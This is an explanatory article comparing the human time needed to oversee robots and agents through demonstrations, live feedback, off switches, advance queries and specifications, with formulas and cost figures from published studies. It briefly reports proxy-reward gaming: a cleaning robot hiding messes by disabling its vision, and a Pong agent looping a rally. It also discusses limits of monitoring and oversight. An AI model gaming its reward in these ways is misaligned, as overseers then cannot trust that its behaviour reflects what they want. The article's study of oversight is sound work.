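# The cost of human oversight of autonomous agents: demonstrations, live feedback and off switches compared with questions and specifications settled in advance

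## Oversight methods and how their human cost is counted

Human oversight of an autonomous agent is the work people do to keep a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software acting as they want. People do some of this work before the agent starts, by answering questions about what they want or writing it down. They do other work while the agent learns or runs, by showing it the task, correcting it, or watching it with a way to stop it. The time and attention all this work takes, called the oversight burden, limits how many agents a person can look after.

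The company 1X takes orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, with US deliveries starting in 2026. According to 1X, NEO arrives with "basic autonomy" and does chores that the owner lists and schedules. For a complex task it does not know, such as laundry, a company expert can supervise it remotely at a scheduled time. 1X presents these sessions as teaching as well as labour, since the robot learns while the job gets done. At the pre-order stage, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO could open a door unaided, but anything longer than about 30 seconds was probably too much for it, and an employee in California would take over. Some of the time the owner saves is therefore spent by the employee instead. Whether the arrangement saves human time overall depends on how soon NEO can do the laundry without the employee.

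NEO is an agent, a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Designers often train a policy with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour and that the agent tries to score highly on. The owner of a cleaning robot wants something like a room she would still be happy with after inspecting it closely. Nobody can write that down completely, so the designer rewards something simpler, such as a floor with no visible dirt. This is a proxy reward, and it can differ from what people want in ways the designer did not foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, gives the example of a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't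 see through.

### The five methods

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, usually a list of situations with the action the person took in each. The agent can copy those actions directly, or it can infer a reward function that would explain them and train on that. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes these as the two main approaches. The demonstrator has to be present throughout each recorded run and competent at the task, which is a problem for tasks that people do badly. But the agent gets an example of the right action at every step.

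Live feedback consists of ratings or corrections that a person gives while the agent is learning or working. A rating can be as simple as "right" or "wrong" for the last action. The trainer has to watch but only needs to judge the behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues report a case in which an agent trained on such ratings outperformed its trainers at the task. A correction, such as pushing a robot arm off its path, gives the agent more information about what it should have done but requires more effort from the person. According to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), an agent given ratings has to learn more through its own exploration, while corrections and demonstrations rely more on human supervision.

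In off-switch monitoring, a person watches the agent and can stop it or block its next action. Each intervention conveys only "stop", and silence conveys only "carry on", but the person has to be there for as long as the agent needs protection because nobody knows beforehand when a stop will be needed. A takeover button helps only if someone notices the hazard in time to press it, and Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available button as proof of effective control.

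A query is a question the agent asks a person to learn what the person wants. The agent can ask it before starting work, as when a robot shows its owner two possible routes through the living room and asks which she prefers. This takes up her time only while she is answering questions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how an agent can choose which type of feedback to request. The agent calculates how much each type would, on average, reduce its uncertainty about the reward function, and requests the type that would reduce it most. A designer can include the human time each type requires in that calculation.

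Inference from a specification treats something a person has already written, typically a proxy reward, as evidence of what they want. Suppose the designer wrote a reward for reaching a goal while keeping off the rug, and checked that it produced good behaviour in a few training rooms. Many other reward functions would have produced the same behaviour in those rooms. In a new room where these functions favour different behaviour, the agent has a reason to act cautiously. The human work is writing the specification, and it ends before the agent is deployed.

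Jeon and colleagues bring all five kinds of input under one model. Each is a choice c from a set of options C, where ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that the option stands for. If r is the reward function the person has in mind, the probability of choosing c is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Bayes' rule then turns an observed choice into an updated estimate of r. The methods differ mainly in the set of options. A demonstrator chooses, in effect, from every behaviour they could have shown, so a single demonstration can exclude a great many reward functions. Someone who presses the off switch chooses between two: the robot stays where it is from that moment on, or it carries on with whatever it was about to do. For a proxy reward, the options are all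 the reward functions the designer might have written instead.

An hour of human time does not always provide the same amount of information. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request at the start, when the agent knew little, while comparisons between two behaviours were the better choice later, for fine-tuning.

### Continuing and front-loaded oversight

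Continuing oversight requires repeated human effort for as long as the agent trains or runs. Off-switch monitoring is the clearest example. Front-loaded oversight, such as advance queries and inference from a specification, requires most of the effort before the agent starts work. Demonstrations and feedback can be either continuing or front-loaded.

Someone can record a batch of demonstrations in an afternoon and give no further input. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as requiring minimal supervisor burden, but explains that it often falls short because the trained robot drifts into situations that the recordings do not contain, where it has nothing to copy. DAgger, a standard algorithm for imitation learning, deals with this by asking the expert for the correct action in every situation the learner reaches, which requires the expert's work throughout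 training. Trainers who give feedback, by contrast, can compare pairs of short clips in one sitting instead of reacting in real time. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the human judgements needed amounted to as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

A practical way to tell continuing oversight from set-up work is to check whether another hour of running, or another copy of the agent, takes more human time. NEO's expert sessions are continuing oversight while the robot still needs them. If it learns to do the laundry, they will have been set-up work. A specification can seem like set-up work, but a change in the job may mean writing a new one.

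The human cost also depends heavily on who decides when a person steps in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, distinguishes expert labelling of the situations a learner reaches, robot-gated requests and human-gated takeovers. Human-gated oversight requires the person to keep watching, because they decide when to step in. In robot-gated oversight the agent asks for help, which frees the person between requests but makes safety depend on the agent's ability to recognise trouble. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that human-gated oversight cannot scale to a few people supervising many robots, such as a warehouse fleet. Their algorithm requests an intervention when the situation is unfamiliar or when the robot's estimated chance of finishing the task is low.

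### Counting the hours

Robot-learning research has often counted data and left out people's time. In *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning*, Johns (2021) separates clock time, which is how long a robot takes to learn a task, from human time, which is how much of that a person spends supervising. Johns reviewed 19 imitation-learning papers from a 2020 robotics conference and found that none measured success against either. Thirteen would have required regular resetting of the scene in real use, most likely by hand, and a count of demonstrations does not include that work. A factory engineer who needs a production line running may care about clock time and accept standing by throughout. In a home, human time probably matters more, even if the robot takes weeks to learn.

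Human time includes setting up, watching and handling interruptions, and each interruption takes time to switch attention as well as time to deal with the problem. A supervisor who takes over a robot has to break off other work, get hold of the controls and figure out what is going on. The LazyDAgger paper has a small example in which each switch of control takes L units of time, each intervention requires two switches, and each corrective action takes one unit. Ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If L is 10, the totals are 220 and 60 units, whereas both would be 20 if switching took no time.

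Adding set-up and watching to these gives a single formula. It is this reference's own bookkeeping device, and no study has validated it as a model of oversight:

$$H = F + N \cdot T \cdot \big(m + r \cdot (L + d)\big)$$

- H is the total human time, in hours.
- F is set-up time in hours: recording demonstrations, answering advance queries, writing a specification.
- N is the number of agents and T the running time of each, in hours.
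- m is the share of running time that a person spends watching.
- r is the number of requests or interruptions per agent per running hour.
- L is the time lost in switching attention, there and back, and d the time spent handling the problem, both in hours per interruption.

The last term follows the ThriftyDAgger paper (Hoque and colleagues), which defines burden as the number of interventions multiplied by the sum of switching time and intervention length. Under constant human-gated supervision, m is 1. Under purely robot-gated supervision, m is close to 0 and the burden depends mainly on r. A fully front-loaded method has m and r both at 0, so H equals F regardless of how many agents run or for how long. That is the appeal of front-loading, but it holds only if the agents can do without help.

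A person who is already watching the agent needs little or no time to switch to correcting it, and the time they spend correcting it should not be counted as both watching and handling. The formula also counts a full human hour for every agent-hour watched, which is too much if one person follows several agents at once. The value r is an average over the whole run, and it should fall as the agent improves. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a training scheme in which the agent needs less human input as it becomes more proficient.

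The formula leaves out mental effort. *ASkDAgger* (2025) reports timing each type of demonstration in a robot assembly task, where the fastest type took about 8 seconds, but cautions that time is only one part of the cost, alongside the demonstrator's cognitive load. The costs also depend on the task and the interface. When every type of demonstration was assumed to cost the same, ASkDAgger's own method had the highest total demonstration cost during training, although it generalised better to unseen tasks. So even a ranking by hours can depend on the cost assigned to each act.

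### Why hours alone do not rank methods

Having no oversight takes no human time, so any comparison of methods also needs the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the overseer lets through, and some statement of how much harm a mistake does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of robots would take 100 harmful actions a month if left alone. One method uses 10 human hours and lets 5 of them through. Another uses 1 hour and lets 20 through. The second saves 9 hours but allows 15 more mistakes, so it is the better choice only if a mistake is less bad than losing 36 minutes of human time. That is probably true of a badly folded shirt, but not of a flooded kitchen.

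Front-loaded methods need slightly different treatment because they work by making the agent attempt fewer harmful actions, and no one is standing by to catch the ones it still attempts. A fair comparison uses the same baseline, an unsupervised agent, and counts how many of the harmful actions that agent would have taken still happen.

Published comparisons usually hold something other than the miss rate fixed. Johns suggests plotting the human time needed to reach a given success rate, such as 90%. The ThriftyDAgger paper sets a limit on the supervisor's burden and looks for the robot policy that best matches the supervisor within it. Both are big improvements on hours alone, but a success rate can hide misses, since a robot can finish the laundry and still break a vase on the way. General measures of capability can't replace a miss rate either. Zhu and Cai point out that a "time horizon",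 the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, does not measure how long the system can safely run unattended.

The miss rate also depends on the hours spent on oversight, and more hours can raise it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists limited time, attention and care among the reasons human evaluators make simple mistakes. An overseer who gets too many approval requests may start to approve them without checking carefully, in which case raising r adds to the burden and lets more harm past.

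"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting good behaviour from an agent when human judgement is scarce. Some objectives take too long to check often, such as how happy a user would be after spending a few hours examining a cleaning robot's work. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible, and these diverge from the real objective. The paper treats human evaluation as a limited resource. In one version of the problem, the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, and may choose which ones, but its performance counts on all of them. It then has to learn which quick checks predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so.

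The term has since taken on a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it similarly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, covers both problems: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate whatever the budget. More hours of evaluation directly help only with the first. The 2016 paper had already described a limit that a larger budget might not remove. If a person has to check an agent's risky experiments before it tries them, there may be too many to check, or they may come too fast for anyone to judge.

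## What demonstrations cost

A person who demonstrates a task doesn't have to judge an agent's experiments, but they do have to perform the task themselves, often dozens of times. The number of repetitions depends on what the agent does with the recordings.

### Copying the action or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning copies the action. The designer trains a policy to predict, from the robot's situation at each recorded step (the state, s), the action a that the person chose, much as one would train a program to label photographs. In the standard version that Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, describe, training picks the policy π with the lowest total

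$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

over n recorded runs of T steps each. (T counts steps here, not running hours as in the formula for human time.) The total is low when π gives a high probability to whatever the person did. Nothing in it reflects why they did it, so the policy has little to go on in a state unlike the recorded ones.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been the best available, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. If a driver slows down near every pedestrian, a cloned policy slows down in scenes like the recorded ones. An agent that has inferred a penalty for passing close to people can apply it on a street that nobody recorded, so each demonstration covers more situations.

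Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person's behaviour in a single task can't identify their reward function, because infinitely many reward functions fit it. For example, a driver might care about pedestrians or only about fines, and these motives would lead to different driving on a road without police.

### Why a fixed set of recordings runs short

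Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much a cloned policy can lose by drifting away from the states in its recordings. Suppose the policy has a chance ε of picking a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². This is because the policy has a chance ε of making a mistake at each of the T steps, and one mistake can take it to a state the recordings don't cover, where it may get every remaining step wrong.

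If a policy errs on 1% of the recorded steps (ε = 0.01) and each run lasts 100 steps (T = 100), it would average one mistake per run without compounding. The bound allows 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes, one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses can be well below the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction whose formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for the same numbers. That is still about 29 times the error rate the designer would have measured on the recordings.

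Their own algorithm, DAgger, has the expert keep labelling the states that the learner reaches. After each round, the designer adds the new labels to the earlier recordings, retrains the policy on all of them, and lets it drive again. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Leaving out the constant, the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 extra mistake when u = 1. If a mistake can take five steps to repair, u = 5 and the extra cost is at most about 5.

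This bound holds only under some fairly demanding conditions:

- Mistakes have to be recoverable. If one slip can ruin the rest of the run, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears.
- Some policy of the type being trained has to match the expert well across all the states gathered in training. The ε in the DAgger bound is this policy's error on states that the learner reached, which may well be harder than the expert's states. Using 0.01 for both therefore flatters DAgger.
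- The training method has to be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.
- The expert has to stay for enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT.

The human time goes into meeting the last condition, which can demand much less in practice than the theory suggests. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a kart-racing game, with a human expert labelling one lap, or about 1,000 steps, per round. Cloning didn't improve as they added laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. At the game's five steering decisions a second, 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of human input.

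The expert's continued presence may be worth less than earlier theory suggested. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with the logarithmic total given above can do much better than the old bound. Its extra cost grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does, and no interactive method can beat it in general for the same number of recorded runs. But this requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues find that growth with T² is unavoidable without some further condition, such as recoverable mistakes. People's actions do vary, so I don't expect linear growth to carry over directly to human demonstrators.

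The answer also depends on the unit of cost. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead of whole runs, and assume that a label given on request costs C times as much as one from an ordinary recording. Interactive labelling then has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ, where R is the range of possible total scores and μ is the worst loss from one wrong action. If R is 100 and μ is 5, R/μ is 20, so requested labels can cost several times as much as recorded ones and still be the better choice. In Li and Zhang's simulated control tasks, interactive labelling matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. Their experts were trained neural networks, though, so the experiments don't show how large C is for a person who has to interrupt other work.

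Robot arms are harder to train from demonstrations because their actions are continuous quantities such as angles and forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. Recordings that cover a good range of states avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies that kind of remedy, and also a policy that carries out a short sequence of actions before choosing again. Changing the policy takes none of the demonstrator's time, so it is the obvious thing to try before recording more.

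### Demonstrating only when surprised

Amin and colleagues ask how many demonstrations an agent needs if it works for the same person over a long series of tasks. In their model, the person's reward in each task combines a part the agent knows, which is specific to that task (such as a reward for parking the car), with a part it doesn't know, which stays the same across tasks (such as courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers). For each task, the agent proposes the policy it expects the person would follow. The person demonstrates only when the proposal falls short of their own best policy by more than a tolerance ε.

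The agent keeps a region of reward functions that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through that centre. The agent fits a new, smaller region around what remains, and carries on. Since the region shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time, and the cuts never remove rewards very close to the true one, the surprises have to run out. Their number is at most on the order of

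$$d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$$

where d is the number of features that the reward depends on (and not handling time, as in the earlier formula). The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, even one chosen to trip the agent up.

This guarantee still allows for many demonstrations. The proof sets an upper limit of 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 demonstrations. This is a worst case, and a person whose tasks resemble each other would probably see far fewer. But Amin and colleagues also prove that, for some sequences of tasks, any algorithm will produce a number of surprises at least proportional to d log(1/ε). If the agent could invent its own tasks, it could find the reward to within 0.01 in about seven demonstrations by repeated halving. In each of these artificial tasks, the person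 would show, for every state, whether they would rather stay there or move to a fixed reference state.

The bound also assumes a very capable human, whose underlying reward never changes, who demonstrates optimal behaviour, and who can tell whether a proposal falls short by more than ε. The human has to make that judgement in every task, including those where the agent does well, so the theorem limits the time spent demonstrating but not the time spent checking. The checking could stop once the agent had identified the reward, but when someone else sets the tasks, the agent can't ensure that it will identify it.

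Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. This is reasonable for a theory of surprise, but it creates another problem for anyone interested in the miss rate, because an inattentive overseer would record fewer surprises and appear to have a better agent.

### Paying for a demonstration or risking a failure

An agent that can estimate its own chance of success doesn't need a person to check each proposal. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, tested such an agent, with a price on both of its options. A demonstration costs 1 unit of human time. A failure costs 5, for the person who has to recover the robot. Before each episode the agent estimates its probability of success p from how it did in similar starting positions, along with the uncertainty σ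 of that estimate. It asks for a demonstration if

$$5\,(1 - p - \alpha\sigma) > 1$$

where α sets how willing it is to try when unsure. With α at 0, it would ask whenever it put its chance of failure above 20%. It learns from the demonstrations and from its own attempts, so it should ask less often over time.

In the main simulated task, a robot arm pushed a block across a table over 1,200 episodes. Averaged over 15 runs, the agent that chose when to ask used 332 demonstrations and had a total cost of 820. An agent that received 300 demonstrations at the start and then worked alone had a total cost of 959. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise, but the comparison covers only one setting of each method, and the other results are less clear. The last column below shows the calculated cost of having a person do every episode, which is 1 unit per episode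 because the experiments assume the person always succeeds.

| Task | Agent chooses when to ask | Demonstrations first, then alone | Person does every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, 1,200 episodes, main comparison | 820 | 959 | 1,200 |
| Block pushing, best setting of each method | 758 | 934 | 1,200 |
| Simulated navigation, 400 episodes, best settings | 358 | 349 | 400 |
| Real robot through a doorway, 400 episodes, one run each | 442 | 517 | 400 |

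At the best settings for block pushing, both methods had about 107 failures, but the agent that chose when to ask used 220 demonstrations instead of 400. In simulated navigation, the other method did slightly better. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to the task being simple enough to learn from demonstrations alone, so the agent had little to gain from its own attempts.

In the real-robot experiment, choosing when to ask did better than demonstrating first, but under the assumed costs both cost more than having a person drive the robot through the doorway all 400 times. Learning lowers the total cost only if the robot then runs for long enough with few failures, and 400 episodes were too few. The assumed costs also leave out the time a person takes to switch attention and to notice that the robot has failed, both of which would raise the true cost of leaving it alone.

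### What robot demonstrations cost in 2025 and 2026

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records. Reported times vary a lot with the task. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) gives about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resetting the scene, so 150 demonstrations took about two hours. For tasks that need two robots, *Duet* (2026) reports an average of 228 seconds per successful recording. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration, or 38 episodes, per person-hour.

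These figures allow a rough estimate for a new task. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used 130 episodes to adapt a robot model called LingBot-VLA to each of 100 tasks. At 48 seconds each, 130 episodes take under two hours. At 38 episodes per person-hour they take about three and a half person-hours, and at Duet's pace a little over eight hours. Current methods therefore seem to need a few hours of human time per task, and considerably more if the task is awkward or the first batch isn't good enough.

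The underlying model, LingBot-VLA, was trained on around 20,000 hours of real-world data from nine types of two-armed robot. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes how training data has generally grown from tens of thousands of teleoperated episodes to tens of thousands of hours, which also include human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts. Hours of data don't include most of the labour, which goes into resets, failed attempts and second operators. If people had teleoperated all 20,000 hours at 14 minutes of data per person-hour, they would have needed about 86,000 person-hours, or 43 people working full time for a year. This is only an illustration, since the 20,000-hour figure doesn't separate teleoperation from other real-world data.

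I don't consider any published price per hour reliable. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts an hour of usable teleoperated data at $290 in North America, for labour alone, and reports a quote of $117 in China. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 per hour of teleoperation. Part of the gap arises because an operator needs more than an hour to produce an hour of data. But even at 14 minutes of data per person-hour, $7.25 is only $31 per hour of data, about a ninth of the North American figure. Both papers use their prices to show when an automated alternative becomes cheaper, so neither is a neutral survey of the market.

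### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Developers of general-purpose robot models can reasonably reply that they collect a large dataset only once, and that every later task and every copy of the robot benefits from it. The illustrative 86,000 person-hours come to 86 hours per use over 1,000 uses, and to less than one hour per use over 100,000. At that point, the few hours of demonstrations for each new task take more time than its share of the dataset.

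Better models can shrink that part too. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, adapted six pretrained models to sets of ten simulated tasks. The model π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations as its predecessor π0, although the two share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations for the whole set, while π0 managed 49.8% after 100. Physical Intelligence, the company behind both models, reports in its *π0.7* announcement (April 2026) that the new model got a robot to fold laundry without any laundry-folding data for that robot. The company presents this as a first sign that the model can recombine skills.

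I think this reply is largely right about the cost of teaching skills, but newer models aren't always better. Chand and Villa Floran also found that N1.5, a 2025 model in NVIDIA's GR00T series, adapted from few demonstrations better than its two successors on three of the four sets. A robot with a success rate of 63.5% also fails more than a third of the time, so it would still need a person nearby. Shared data is less help with what a particular person wants. A model trained on data from thousands of kitchens may be able to put a mug away, but that data doesn't show which shelf this household uses.

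Researchers are also trying to reduce the time each demonstration takes. One way is to film people doing the task with their own hands. Teleoperation took 2.6 to 5.3 times as long as this in *RoboPaint*'s tests (2026), with the largest gaps on complicated jobs such as folding clothes. Another way is to generate demonstrations in simulation. *DREAM* (2026) needed 36 and 95 minutes of preparation for its two tasks, almost all of it computation, and then a few seconds per demonstration. This made it faster overall than teleoperation beyond 73 and 168 demonstrations, respectively. However, each generated demonstration was less useful than a teleoperated one, and generated demonstrations gave better results only in much larger numbers.

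Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a stronger result with a system in which a coding agent rebuilds the task in simulation, writes a controller that performs it, and writes the test for success. On five real-robot tasks, policies trained on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, against 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated episodes. An hour of data cost $107, just below the Chinese quote and well under half the North American one. The person supplies a single recording of the robot in the scene and a written description of the task and what counts as success. This removes nearly all of the demonstrator's work, but it replaces the demonstration with a specification, which has to mention precautions that a person teleoperating the robot would take without being told, such as not knocking over a vase.

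## What live feedback and correction cost

Live feedback can convey wishes that nobody thought to write down. A person watching a robot can object when its elbow drifts towards a vase, whereas a written specification has to mention the vase in advance. But someone has to be available while the agent learns, and how available depends on the kind of feedback.

A live rating has to come within a second or so of the behaviour, so the trainer can't look away. Someone who corrects a robot by taking over the controls has to know how to operate it and be able to get to it quickly. People can compare pairs of recorded clips hours later, and one person can get through several hundred comparisons in a sitting.

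### Ratings given as the agent acts

Two early systems, TAMER (2008) and COACH (2017), interpret the same button press differently. TAMER trains a model to predict the person's ratings and uses the predictions as a reward function. COACH treats each rating as a judgement of the agent's current policy. The difference matters because people stop praising good behaviour once it becomes routine, whereas a reward function keeps rewarding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that TAMER's agents can forget what they have learned as a result.

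In COACH, silence leaves the policy alone. The basic update after each step is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, η sets the size of the update, and f is the rating: +1, −1 or 0. A rating of +1 makes action a more likely in state s, −1 makes it less likely, and 0 changes nothing. Because people react late, the algorithm attaches each rating to a slightly earlier step. It also passes some of the credit or blame to the steps before that, with a weight that shrinks by a fixed factor each time. In the experiments of Arumugam and colleagues the factor was 0.35, so the step before the rated one counted for 35% as much, and the one before that for about 12%.

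Their own version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network that works from screen images. Such networks usually need far more examples than a person can rate, so the researchers first trained the image-processing layers on 10,000 pictures from an agent moving at random. This meant the trainer didn't have to teach the agent to interpret images. The researchers also stored the rated stretches of behaviour and reused them for many updates. A trainer who keeps pressing the button without seeing any effect will probably give up, so they kept the policy from giving any one action too high a probability. That way, a few ratings would visibly change what the agent did.

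The tests took place in a small room in Minecraft. In one task the agent had to walk to a gold block, and in the other it had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but needed many ratings before its behaviour changed at all.

Fifteen minutes is very little human time, but the conditions were favourable. Both trainers were among the paper's authors, the game ran at a fifth of its normal speed to give them time to react, and they had tuned the algorithm's settings at length. The number of ratings also understates the trainer's time. A hundred ratings in 15 minutes is one every nine seconds, and the trainer has to watch in between, so m in the formula for human time is 1 for the whole of training.

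Ratings have since partly merged with corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with others, including RLIF, which treats a person's takeover as a bad rating for the steps that led up to it. The person therefore rates and corrects in one act.

### Comparing recorded clips

Rating an agent in real time is practical only if the agent learns fast. Many agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict a person's judgements and then scores the agent's behaviour in the person's place. Three processes run side by side:

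1. The agent acts and learns by trial and error, with the reward model's predictions as its reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or marks the two as impossible to compare.
3. The reward model retrains on all the judgements so far.

If the model predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, its prediction that the person will prefer the first is

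$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(R_1)}{\exp(R_1) + \exp(R_2)}$$

This is the choice rule from the first section with two options and β set to 1. For totals of 3 and 1, it gives about an 88% chance that a person picks the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the prediction to about 84%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

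To save human time, the program selects the pairs for which its predictions of the person's judgement are most uncertain. It trains three reward models on different samples of the judgements, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows the person those on which the models' predictions differ most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The simulated robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Comparisons help with tasks like this because it is easy to recognise a backflip but hard to write a reward function for one.

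Christiano and colleagues put the saving at roughly a factor of 1,000, measured in interactions. The saving in hours may well be smaller. For example, if an agent gathers 1,000 hours of experience and a person spends five hours on comparisons, that person spends one two-hundredth of the time needed to watch everything. Even so, human time no longer dominated the expense. The researchers estimated that the labelling for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

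The agents didn't always learn well from these hours. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons reached most of the performance of agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on human comparisons often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer artificial comparisons generated from the game's true score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run.

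People can judge clips some time after they are recorded, but they can't do all the judging before training gets under way. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start (using artificial judgements), the agents did badly because the reward model had been trained only on their early behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally over and over.

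People therefore have to keep making comparisons throughout training, though at a falling rate. When the agent has taken twice as many steps, they make about half as many comparisons per unit of time, so each doubling of the training time adds about the same number. If going from one to two million steps takes 100 comparisons, going from two to four million takes another 100. This continuing oversight takes fairly little human effort.

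Developers later trained chatbots with the same approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, by having people compare written answers instead of clips. In robotics, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) collects these comparisons while the robot is running. The robot asks a person to choose between two possible next actions, but only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Suppose moving a cup to the correct destination is worth 10 points and moving it to the wrong one is worth nothing. If left and right are equally likely to be correct, guessing earns 5 points on average and asking someone reliable earns 10, so asking adds 5 points. If the robot is 95% sure, asking adds only 0.5. The designer sets how many points a question must add before the robot asks it.

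In a driving simulation, this method scored better than two simpler rules for asking and used fewer questions on average. The person doesn't have to watch between questions but must answer when one arrives, so live comparisons are less convenient than judging clips in batches.

### Corrections and the cost of switching

Corrections carry the switching cost described in the first section. In their work on LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues proposed measuring the burden as L·C + D, where C counts the switches of control in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs. In the later ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues write it as

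$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

Here C counts only the switches from robot to person in an episode, L covers the delay in both directions, and I is the number of actions per intervention. The unit is one step, the time to perform one action.

Suppose a robot hands over control 10 times in an episode, each switch to the person and back takes 20 steps, and each intervention lasts 15 actions. The burden is 10 × (20 + 15) = 350 steps. If the robot hands over only 5 times and the person performs 25 actions each time, the burden is 5 × (20 + 25) = 225 steps. Of the 125 steps saved, 100 come from switching less often and 25 from the person performing fewer actions. If the five interventions lasted 30 actions each, the person would perform the same 150 actions as in the first case, but the burden would be only 250 steps.

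LazyDAgger gets longer interventions by using two thresholds. The robot hands control to the person when it predicts that its next action would differ from the person's by more than the first threshold. It takes control back only when the actual difference falls below the second, lower threshold. LazyDAgger's predecessor, SafeDAgger, uses one threshold for both decisions, so control can switch back and forth.

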